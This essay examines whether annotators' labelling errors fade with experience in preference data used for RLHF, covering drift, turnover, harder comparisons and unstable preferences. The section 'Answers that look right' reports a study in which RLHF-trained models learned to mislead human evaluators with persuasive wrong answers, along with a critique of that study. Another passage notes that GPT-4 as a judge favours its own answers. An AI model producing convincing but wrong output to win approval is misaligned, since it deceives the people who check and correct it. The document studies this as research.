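
Average accuracy can stay stable while some annotators become less accurate. In the public dataset CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures with known right answers into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first hundred pictures and the second. If every worker had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the dataset average, chance would produce only one or two such cases. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so a project that relied on those checks would have kept them.

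Mou and colleagues used three of the 18 workers as models for simulated experts whose reliability drifts. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another briefly dropped to about 15% accuracy after the hundredth picture, then fully recovered. The third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers chose these workers because they drifted, and all 18 make up only 0.7% of the dataset. But even a short lapse like the second worker's can exceed the cap on corruption if the errors lean systematically in one direction.

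Even experienced annotators' accuracy can also change over a few hours. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Labelling can also get worse over a whole project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students discussed their disagreements on 65 practice tweets, then labelled seven batches without seeing one another's labels. The tweets had no independent correct labels, so accuracy could not be measured. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two of the students also produced longer and longer runs of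 identical labels, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were labelling automatically.

The longer runs are weak evidence of carelessness. Given the mix of labels in the final dataset, a careful annotator who saw the tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 in length. The students' averages rose from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and a change in the mix of tweets could explain at least part of the rise.

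The students' schedules may also explain the fall in agreement. Their agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, but 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last batch, which ran into the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar frame of mind. Agreement of 0.98 is so high for tweets with an ambiguous tone that the students may also have been talking to each other. If they were, the early agreement was inflated, and its later fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's labels got worse.

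Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing annotators with their own earlier answers, but they rarely do. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such a comparison. In their own experiment, 16 crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and labelled them again two weeks later. Workers' second answers matched their first 74.2% of the time. Every worker's rate was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people cannot account for the inconsistency. The overall rate is probably lower than in most annotation, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

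The experiment had two sessions and no right answers, so it couldn't show whether anyone improved. Abercrombie and colleagues also review two earlier studies that varied the time between sessions, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people agreed with themselves less often as the interval grew, as they did in the gambling experiments. Sessions held close together may therefore make annotators look more consistent than they are.

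### When weaker annotators leave

A project's labels can improve even if none of its annotators do. Suppose 160 people start work, half of them right 90% of the time and half right 70% of the time, and nobody's accuracy changes. Average accuracy starts at 80%. If half of the remaining weaker annotators leave after every hundred labels and all the stronger ones stay, the average rises to 83.3%, then 86%, then 87.8%. Because the gains are rapid at first and level off near 90%, they look just like a learning curve.

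In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, 200 of the 267 workers who faced the 96% threshold and could see their scores stopped once their score fell below it. The score covered the last 30 gold items, so two mistakes were enough to fail. A worker with an accuracy of 95.5%, the median in a pilot study, would make at least two mistakes in about 39% of such sets. A strict threshold therefore removes unlucky workers along with weak ones, and the past scores of those who remain overstate their accuracy.

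The same problem affects comparisons between experienced annotators and everyone else. In *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su (2014) had 145 workers highlight disease names in abstracts of medical papers, then scored the highlights against expert annotations. The workers got unusually detailed feedback. They saw every mistake they had made on the first four abstracts and on about a tenth of the later ones. On the rest, they could compare their highlights with other workers' when available. The average F1 score was 0.764 for all workers and 0.791 for those who completed at least a hundred abstracts.

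Practice or feedback could explain this difference. Good and colleagues report that in their earlier trials, workers who received feedback did better than those who had only instructions. But people who did well from the start may also have stayed longer. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same people's early and late work, not just the two averages.

Researchers can create a similar effect by excluding people. Schmarje and colleagues dropped one of their five annotators, who did not reach the required score, and removed that person's training results. The gains of seven to nine points therefore describe only the four annotators who reached that score.

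Hata and colleagues compared each long-term worker's early work with their later work, so they did not mistake the departure of weaker workers for learning. But their sample was still selective, because only 128 of the 2,179 people who wrote questions and answers completed 100 tasks, and workers who were getting worse may have left before then.

Drop-out can improve the labels a learning algorithm receives. In the example with 160 annotators, the later labels are more accurate on average, so it would make sense to give them more weight. But no individual annotator is becoming more accurate, so once the weaker annotators have left, accuracy stays at 90% however many more labels the others supply.

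### Why speed and confidence are poor guides

Annotators usually get faster with practice, whether or not they get more accurate. The verifiers in Hata and colleagues' data took 4.5 seconds per question at the start and less than 3.4 at the end, while their accuracy hardly changed. The people who labelled building entrances got both faster and more accurate. The Setswana students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to less than nine, but their agreement fell.

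Even among the Setswana students, working faster does not seem to have caused the disagreement. They sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on those they all agreed on. By contrast, among the people who labelled entrances with the full rules, those who took longer were more accurate. How speed relates to accuracy seems to depend on the task and the instructions.

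Workers can also save effort without lowering their accuracy scores. Hata and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the long-term workers who described images ended up writing generic phrases that would fit almost any picture. The phrases were true, so they counted as correct, but they contained little information.

Confidence is an equally unreliable sign of improvement. In Markiewicz and colleagues' study, annotators' average certainty about their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. It rose even among the non-experts, whose agreement with one another had fallen slightly. The researchers report, however, that annotators rated their own performance lower on a separate workload questionnaire after the second round.

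One of the five annotators interviewed said that the later dialogues seemed more ambiguous and that uncertainty became more frequent. This could be a sign of learning, if the annotator had begun to notice distinctions that were easy to miss at first. A program that gave more weight to confident labels would then give this person's labels less weight as their judgement improved.

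## When the annotators are replaced or the comparisons get harder

The fourth premise is that the algorithm's round number, t, reflects the annotators' experience and that comparisons get no harder. It can fail even if every annotator improves exactly as the decay assumption requires. The bound C·t^(ρ−1) falls as t increases, but people learn from the labels they supply themselves. Comparisons may also be easy in a project's first week but hard a year later, when better models write the answers.

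### Rounds and experience

Suppose a project needs 100,000 labels, and each annotator's error on their nth label is n^(−1/2), the curve that comes from averaging one's experiences. If one person gives every label, n equals t and the errors add up to about 630. If a fixed pool of 100 people take turns, each gives 1,000 labels with errors that add up to about 62, for a total of about 6,200. If each annotator leaves after 200 labels and a beginner takes over, the project goes through 500 people, each with errors that add up to about 27, for a total of about 13,400.

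The fixed pool still satisfies the decay assumption. At round t, each member has supplied about t/100 labels, so the error is about 10/√t, which means ρ = ½ and C = 10. More generally, a pool of K people multiplies C by K^(1−ρ), which weakens the regret guarantee.

With constant replacement, the average error stays at 0.134 per label throughout the project. After a million labels, the fixed pool's total error has roughly tripled to 19,900, while the total with replacement has grown tenfold to 134,000. The total with replacement grows in proportion to T (ρ = 1), even though each annotator learns at the rate of ρ = ½.

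The cap applies to every round, so even one annotator who joins late can force C to be large. If a beginner with an error of 1 joins at round 90,000, C must be at least 300 at ρ = ½, even though that person's first 200 labels add only 27 units to total corruption. A limit on total corruption therefore describes a project with occasional newcomers better than a falling cap does, and the designer has to rely on the weaker guarantee for errors that can come at any time.

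All these totals hold only if the errors are in the same direction. If the 500 short-term annotators had independent misperceptions, most of the error would cancel, leaving a typical net total of about 27 × √500, or 600. Turnover does the most damage when beginners share their mistakes, as they did in the wheelchair-access experiment, where people with vague instructions mostly erred by overlooking barriers.

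### How many labels people supply

Most published workloads are at or below the 200 labels in the replacement example. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset with 40,476 comparisons of language-model answers. More than 6,400 people took part, and each comparison needed three to five labels, which makes roughly 19 to 32 labels per person. The true average is somewhat higher because the team discarded some comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 67 comparisons per person among the 3,603 annotators of Meta's Community Alignment dataset. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has four labels for each of 10,461 comparisons from 227 people, or about 184 labels per person.

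Some studies also use small, stable pools. *The urban right to AI* (2026), part of a public-space design project, had 18 participants make 42,235 comparisons between pairs of images over five two-week batches. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) recruited a much larger pool of 2,033 people to judge the movements of a simulated walker. The last column of the table shows the average error per label if everyone supplied the stated number of labels and learned at the rate n^(−1/2).

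| Source | Annotators | Labels per person | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | over 6,400 | about 19 to 32 | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 | 67 (median) | 0.22 |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 2,033 | 138 (mean) | 0.16 |
| *ResponseRank* | 227 | 184 (mean) | 0.14 |
| *The urban right to AI* | 18 | about 2,350 (mean) | 0.04 |

These averages understate the experience behind a typical label, because prolific annotators supply more of the labels. In the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, annotators supplied between 1 and 1,897 labels each, with a standard deviation of 166, so a label picked at random came, on average, from someone who supplied about 340. Labelling was even more concentrated in an early Anthropic project. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*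 that roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data when the team first reviewed its contributors.

Workload is only a rough guide to turnover, since someone who supplies 67 labels to one dataset may have supplied thousands to others. Figures on when annotators join and leave are harder to find. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that technical reports often explain their choices about annotators only partly or not at all. Bai and colleagues say that their pool of workers changed during the project and that its quality probably improved. They mention this because it complicates their results. They were also updating the model about once a week, so any improvement in the labels coincided with improvement in the model's answers.

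Short stays also make it hard to see whether an annotator is improving. If one comparison in ten is a gold item, an annotator who supplies 67 labels answers about seven of them. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 15 percentage points. The problem is worse in preference tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that these tasks typically have no true label, and that an annotator who disagrees with the company's expert may simply have different preferences.

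### Closer in quality or harder to judge

Comparisons can get harder in two ways that affect the algorithm differently. The options may become closer in quality, which reduces the true utility gap, or their quality may become harder to judge, which increases the corruption even if the gap stays the same.

The link function already accounts for a smaller gap between the options. If the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and no labels are corrupted, the better option's share of choices falls from 62.2% to 52.5%. A program then needs about 25 times as many labels to detect the difference, but it will still get the right answer, and picking the wrong option does less harm.

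Suppose that a corruption of −0.2 works against the better option. With a gap of 0.5, that option still wins 57.4% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the corruption stays the same, it wins only 47.5%. If the gap stays at 0.5 but the corruption grows to −0.7, it wins 45%. Accuracy falls by a similar amount in both cases, but the annotator's judgement got worse only in the second, where each mistake also means choosing an option that is worse by 0.5 rather than 0.1.

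Rising difficulty can cancel the effect of learning. Suppose experience alone would reduce an annotator's corruption to t^(−1/2), while growing difficulty multiplies it by t^b. The corruption is then t^(b−1/2), which is the decay assumption with ρ = ½ + b. With b = 0.25, the corruption at round 10,000 is 0.1, compared with 0.01 from experience alone. If b = 0.5, the corruption stays constant, and if b is larger, it grows.

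Real data tend to mix the two kinds of difficulty. Bai and colleagues found that their preference model predicted workers' choices less accurately when both answers were good. They list three possible reasons: sophisticated answers may take more skill to tell apart, the data contained few very good answers to learn from, and two very good answers usually have similar scores. Only the first would increase corruption.

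Some errors occur because answers are hard to judge. In one reported example, workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A broken link looks just like a working one until someone clicks it, so this error would persist even if the two answers were far apart in quality.

### A walker that learns from human judgement

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple ran an early experiment to measure how reliable human labels remain as the behaviour being judged improves. A program learned to make a simulated two-legged figure stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of video clips, and the program learned from the majority verdicts on 100 of the pairs. It then practised and produced new clips for the next round. For comparison, other copies of the program learned from a synthetic labeller, which always chose the clip with the higher score on a hand-written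 reward for the task.

The researchers measured success with the same reward, as a fraction of what a program trained directly on that reward achieved at the same stage. After the first round, when everyone judged the same clips of nearly random movement, human labels worked better than synthetic ones, scoring 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. After the last round, synthetic labels worked better, scoring 0.96 against 0.61 for standing, 0.91 against 0.80 for walking and 0.60 against 0.53 for running.

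Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to compare clips once the figure is close to the target behaviour, but their other measurements only partly support this. In the last two rounds, human labels matched the synthetic ones less often for walking, but slightly more often for standing and running. Agreement among the annotators also rose from about 0.1 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers suggest that choosing may have become easier.

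The performance gap also appeared only after feedback had ended, when the program had to apply what it had learned to new movements, so it may have extrapolated badly from good labels. The reward used to score the results had also produced the synthetic labels, which put human labels at a disadvantage wherever people had a different but reasonable idea of how to stand well.

The figure that learned to walk from human labels ended up running, with both feet off the ground, which suggests that the annotators shared an error. Perhaps most of them mistook a fast, confident gait for a good walk. They would then agree with one another more, even though their labels led the program away from the task.

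### Answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. They asked 35 experienced readers which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The readers had three minutes and saw a model's argument for one of the answers. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Each group judged output on 250 problems from a model before and after RLHF.

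| Task | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, but 71% to 90% of them, depending on the task, made more errors. In the first row, they did worse than a coin toss, which random mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce. The evaluators had the same skills as before, but their judgements were more corrupted because the outputs had changed.

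How often ordinary training has this effect is much less certain. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment. The training process had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model had not seen the passages at all. A model in that position can't learn to be right, but it can still learn to sound right. (Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was a deliberate part of the design, because real evaluators often lack it too.)

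Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training for the second row of the table with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Shortened inputs had affected about a third of the programming problems. The original error rates are still good evidence that persuasive wrong answers can fool careful people, but they may greatly overstate how many such answers normal training produces.

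### When the experts' own answers are wrong

Both experiments used systems far weaker than today's. The 2024 models had about seven billion parameters, and experts working without a time limit could reliably find their mistakes, which is not always true of current systems.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and ordinary software, solved 49 of the 50. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

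If those first solutions had been gold items in a labelling project, the project would have marked down any annotator who preferred the model's correct answer, and so underrated its best annotators on the problems where good judgement was scarcest. More practice at labelling would not have helped, because the specialists already knew the subject as well as anyone.

These problems had definite numerical answers, so the specialists could find their mistakes by redoing the calculation. They wrote their solutions in advance rather than choosing between two answers, so the results don't give an error rate for annotators. A check that starts from a disagreement also can't reveal an error that the model and the specialist share. No calculation can settle which of two company strategies or two readings of a poem is better, and a shared error in such a comparison could go unnoticed indefinitely.

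### Whether training, specialists and AI assistance can keep up

Developers can respond by screening and training annotators, which reduces newcomers' errors. Annotators for the image dataset in *HPSv3* (2025) first had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Someone who matches the artists on 90% of such pairs would pass 96% of the time, compared with 24% for someone who matches them on 70%.

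In the earlier example of constant replacement, if training gives each newcomer the equivalent of 100 labels of experience, the total error over 100,000 labels falls from 13,400 to about 7,300. The total still grows in proportion to the number of labels, because training lowers the level of error but doesn't make it shrink over time.

Specialists are another option, and AI companies are paying heavily for them. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that one supplier of lawyers, doctors and PhD holders is on pace to earn nearly $1 billion a year from this work. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming. Agreement among annotators was about 0.89 for science and 0.90 for code, as high as for general questions, which suggests that specialists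 can handle harder material.

But that figure comes from data already filtered for agreement. The team kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and dropped the comparison if even those three differed widely. This removes the cases where difficulty would show up as disagreement. Annotators who agree may also share a mistake, and the physics problems show that specialists make mistakes too.

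AI assistance is the only one of these remedies that could improve as fast as the models annotators judge. The physicists' experience is evidence for it, because a model's answer led them to errors they had missed. The workers who measured vertebrae also improved more when they could see a computer's suggestions. Researchers have had models write critiques, generate test cases and debate each other in front of a human judge. But Wen and colleagues found that, as of 2024, most of this work had not tested whether the help catches subtle, misleading errors.

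An assistant may also favour the answers it is supposed to check. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, as a judge, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to answer like it. They barred their annotators from using language models but encouraged web searches.

If all annotators consult the same assistant, its bias shifts every label in the same direction. Suppose an assistant removes all the personal errors of the 500 short-term annotators but shifts every judgement by 0.05. Over 100,000 labels, the total error is 5,000. Without the assistant, the total would be 13,400 if the annotators all made the same mistakes, but only 600 if their mistakes were independent. The assistant therefore greatly reduces the error in the first case and greatly increases it in the second.

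## Whether there is a fixed preference to approach

The decay assumption requires a fixed true utility gap between the options being compared. Without one, it can fail even if annotators improve, stay with the project and judge comparisons that never get harder. A question about a historical date has a fixed answer, but economists and psychologists have long disputed whether people have equally fixed preferences about taste, tone or harm, and labels alone can't settle that dispute.

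### Three histories behind the same labels

If the earlier viewer has a true gap of 0.5 between films A and B and her corruption is −1/√t, her chance of picking A rises from 37.8% at round 1 to 62.0% at round 10,000. But two other histories produce the same chances in every round.

| History | True gap, round 1 | True gap, round 10,000 | Corruption, round 1 | Corruption, round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
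| She always preferred A, and her errors faded | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Her taste moved from B to A, without errors | −0.5 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| She always preferred B, and her errors grew | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.99 |

More labels of the same kind can't distinguish these histories. The difference matters to a designer who wants to know which film is better for the viewer, but not to one who only wants to predict clicks, because all three histories predict the same next choice.

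Whether the viewer's preference is fixed also changes the regret. If the corruption is ten times as large, at −10/√t, she favours B until round 400. A recommender that offers only B until then has a regret of about 98 if A was better all along, but none if her taste changed.

The scale parameter λ has a similar problem, because only the product of λ and the utility gap affects choices. Campbell and colleagues therefore caution that an apparent change in randomness may be a change in all of a person's preferences by the same proportion. For example, a viewer whose choices become steadier may be making fewer errors or may have come to care more about films.

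### Deciding which answers to trust

Calling the early answers errors therefore requires a further judgement that the later ones have more authority. That judgement is sometimes easy to make. Suppose a new annotator prefers answers that cite web pages. After a month she starts clicking the links, finds that many are dead, and stops rewarding them. Her later view is better informed, and she would probably take back her early labels if someone showed them to her.

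Another annotator starts out liking answers that open with a friendly remark. After reading 5,000 of them, she is sick of friendly remarks and picks the answer without one, though she has learned nothing new about the answers. Most users read far fewer, so her early labels are probably a better guide to what users like. If both annotators' labels follow the same curve, a method that assumes errors shrink over time will treat the later labels as equally reliable in both cases.

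In a 2015 email exchange published in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024), Kahneman suggested letting people decide which of their answers to trust. In one of his examples, people are asked whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing the one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who had refused to replace the lost ticket often changed their minds once they heard the cash question, while those who heard the cash question first kept to their decision to buy. Kahneman inferred that people saw their answer about the cash as closer to what they really wanted.

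Kahneman also gave an example where this approach fails. People who choose differently between the same health programmes depending on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost don't know which answer to keep once they see the contradiction. He concluded that in such cases there is no true preference to find. Both observations were informal. Sugden doubts that the approach works as widely as Kahneman believed, because people's views about which answer expresses their true self may also depend on the context.

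Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants mostly stood by their last choice between gambles. A labelling project could similarly ask annotators whether they stand by a sample of their old labels, but they could only say which label they prefer now. An annotator who had grown tired of friendly remarks would also choose her later label, even if the earlier one matched her preference at the time.

### The case for discovery

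The economist Charles Plott set out the most optimistic view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent preferences but, because of biases, don't always act on them in unfamiliar situations. With enough experience and good enough incentives, they make considered choices that reflect the preferences they had all along. If this is right, early choices that depart from those preferences are errors, and such errors should fade.

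Some well-known anomalies weaken with repetition. People often demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which is odd if they have one value for it. Campbell and colleagues cite experiments by Plott and Kathryn Zeiler in which this gap shrank as people made repeated valuations.

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner lake. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Contrasting NOAA guidelines with learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, used it to test the hypothesis directly against two rivals. One was that people already know their values, which would justify the official American guidelines' recommendation of a single yes-or-no question about one amount. The other was that people's answers are consistent with one another but depend on an arbitrary starting point.

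Bateman and colleagues asked people whether they would pay one amount, then asked about a higher amount if they agreed or a lower one if they refused. Studies with this format had usually found that the first amount influenced the second answer and that the two answers implied different values. Bateman and colleagues found that repetition overturned both results, and they rejected the two rival views in favour of one in which preferences converge through learning. Campbell and colleagues describe the result more cautiously than Hess and colleagues do, saying that the anomalies weakened rather than disappeared.

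It is less clear what the respondents learned. Campbell and colleagues distinguish institutional learning, in which people learn the rules of the market or survey, from value learning, in which they learn their own preferences for the good. A respondent might at first take the second amount as an attempt to haggle, then realise that it is just another question. Her answers would improve without her learning anything about how much she values a lake. Hess and colleagues report that the anomalies faded as people valued one good after another. This suggests that much of the learning was about the procedure, since people learn little about the worth of one good by valuing another.

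An annotator likewise has to learn what the buttons do and what the project means by "helpful". This learning can remove real labelling errors, but it often ends early, and it can't help when she has no view on a comparison. Any further decline in errors would have to come from value learning, but annotators often lack the incentives and the experience of outcomes that Plott's hypothesis requires.

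Experiments have also produced evidence against the hypothesis. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Sugden and colleagues found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice even after repeated experience with real incentives, sometimes in markets.

In his 1996 reply to Plott, Kahneman objected to the method of explanation itself, comparing it to a theory of vision that explains only illusions and takes accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, and they use the same cue when they judge correctly. A model with a fixed utility and a separate corruption term similarly explains errors separately from correct labels. If an annotator uses length as a sign of effort, that habit produces both her correct labels and her mistakes, so practice won't necessarily remove only the mistakes.

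### Preferences that people construct when asked

The opposing view is that people often have no preference to discover. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may prefer A to B when choosing directly but rate B higher on a numerical scale. Slovic later argued that people don't have a complete ranking of everything, and that when asked to choose, they build a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. If someone's choice implies that they value A more than B by 0.5, and their ratings imply that they value B more than A by 0.5, it isn't obvious which gap corruption should be measured from.

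Reversals alone don't refute the view that people discover their preferences, because someone still finding out what she likes may also change her mind. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017) develop a formal theory in which people must learn their preferences from experience, and they suggest it could explain several known kinds of reversal.

The experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) are harder to explain that way. The researchers asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless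 trackball, so their ranking of the two products was consistent even though the prices they offered were arbitrary.

In the next experiment, 132 people first heard an unpleasant 30-second noise, so they knew what they were pricing. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths, nine times in all, with real payments. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents. Both groups demanded more for longer noises, but their prices showed no sign of converging. If the effect of the starting amount had faded in proportion to 1/√n, only a third of it would have remained by the ninth price.

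Although the order of the products was stable, another of the experiments found that an earlier question changed people's choices even when, as with pairwise labels, no prices were involved. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or listen to the noise, for one minute in one group and three minutes in the other. In later choices between the drink and noises of many lengths, people in the first group preferred the noise if it lasted up to 82 seconds on average, compared with 162 seconds in the second. If the noise lasted two minutes, a typical member of the first group would have chosen the drink, and a typical member of the second would have chosen the noise.

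In a separate experiment, however, people's starting amounts did not detectably change how they ranked the noise among everyday annoyances such as missing a bus. Arbitrary starting points seem to matter most when people must decide how much of one thing is worth how much of another.

Annotators often have to trade one quality off against another. The choice is easy if one answer is more accurate and otherwise the same, but if it is more detailed and also longer, they have to decide how much extra length the detail is worth. Suppose the longer answer has one extra unit of detail and 1.5 extra units of length, and the annotator's utility gap is w − 1.5, where w is the weight she puts on detail. She picks the longer answer 37.8% of the time if w = 1 (a gap of −0.5) and 62.2% of the time if w = 2 (a gap of 0.5). If her first few comparisons happened to set w, she may keep using that weight for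 years. A program that pooled many annotators' labels would then partly learn an average of the weights they happened to start with.

*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

### Why growing consistency fits both views

People should become more consistent whether they are discovering their preferences, because their mistakes disappear, or constructing them, because they treat early decisions as precedents for later ones. The rise in consistency that Spicer and colleagues found in repeated gambles is therefore compatible with either view. The stable preferences of two thirds of people in the Lough Melvin survey are also compatible with both, since their first few answers could have fixed the rest.

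Ariely and colleagues found that bids can become more consistent even when they start from an arbitrary amount. They held auctions in which six to eight bidders, who could see one another's bids, competed to be paid for listening to a noise. Bids converged in seven of the eight groups, but each group settled around its own value. For a one-minute noise, bids averaged 67 cents in groups that had started with an amount of 10 cents and $2.11 in groups that had started with a dollar. A manager who measured agreement within one of the seven groups would have seen it improve steadily.

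Researchers can test between the two views by randomly assigning people different starting points and checking whether their judgements converge with experience. For example, a labelling project could show half its new annotators practice examples in which short answers win and the other half examples in which long answers win. Both groups would then label the same comparisons without seeing each other's labels.

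Random assignment makes the average true gap the same in both groups, apart from chance. If each person's corruption after n comparisons is at most C·n^(ρ−1), the groups' average perceived gaps can differ by at most 2C·n^(ρ−1). With C = 1 and ρ = ½, this limit is 0.1 after 400 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. If annotators construct their preferences from the practice examples, the groups' averages may continue to differ while each group becomes more consistent.

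The experiment could be fairly small. With 100 annotators in each group, it would detect a lasting difference of about 4.5 percentage points in the share of long answers picked, or roughly 0.18 in utility, about four times in five. This assumes that the share varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 11 points.

Convergence would be evidence against lasting effects of the starting point, but it wouldn't prove that the preference was there from the beginning. After thousands of friendly remarks, both groups could come to dislike them, and their labels would then converge on a preference that neither group had at the start.

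Bateman and colleagues found that people converge, but Ariely and colleagues found that they don't. The nine prices in Ariely and colleagues' session of about 25 minutes may be too few for slow learning to appear. The two studies also used different goods and methods, and some of the learning in the valuation survey may have been about the format. Neither result applies directly to annotators who make thousands of comparisons.

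### Recent doubts about preference labels

Three papers from 2026 question whether the labels used to train language models measure fixed preferences. None of them followed annotators long enough to test whether the problems fade.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same annotator had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 25 cases, they concluded that the annotator had no real preference. One such annotator scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, they thought that the annotator had constructed a preference on the spot. One of these annotators gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. These proportions apply only to cases chosen for their inconsistency, and they depend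 on the researchers' judgement about where a stable preference is plausible.

With practice, the first annotator might start giving every greeting a 50. Her inconsistency would disappear, but she would only have adopted a rule. The second might come to see neutral answers as balanced. This would look like shrinking error, even if she could as easily have come to see them as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that someone who consistently misreads a criterion, for example by taking "helpful" to mean only "informative", can pass every consistency check. Without feedback, she has no reason to change her reading.

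This makes it harder to interpret their finding that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. The inconsistent annotators gave more permissive ratings, so the verdicts became stricter without them. But the consistent annotators aren't necessarily right. They may just be applying a simple rule, such as rating anything alarming near 100. Ratings near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could make strict annotators look more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way produces better reward models.

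Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choices are switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One praised a swapped-in answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

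The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Two in five participants also showed some awareness of the swap, and some wrote justifications that fitted the answer they had really chosen. The result is better evidence that people often don't know clearly what they preferred or why. Wu cites earlier experiments in which such swaps changed people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions. If false records of past choices can shape later choices, researchers who ask annotators which of two old labels they stand by shouldn't tell them which came first.

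With experience, annotators might spot swaps more often because they know what they look for in an answer, or less often because they read less carefully. Twenty comparisons are too few to tell which. Even if detection improved, that would show only that annotators remember their choices, not that they had a preference before choosing.

Missing preferences may do harm even if they are most common when two answers are about equally good. Wu tested the effect of wrong labels on such pairs by reversing 30% of the labels in a public dataset before training reward models. When the reversed pairs were the closest ones, the smaller of two models changed its ranking of 40% of held-out pairs, compared with 23% when they were the clearest ones. But reversing labels is a much more severe change than a lack of preference, which would produce labels favouring each answer about half the time.

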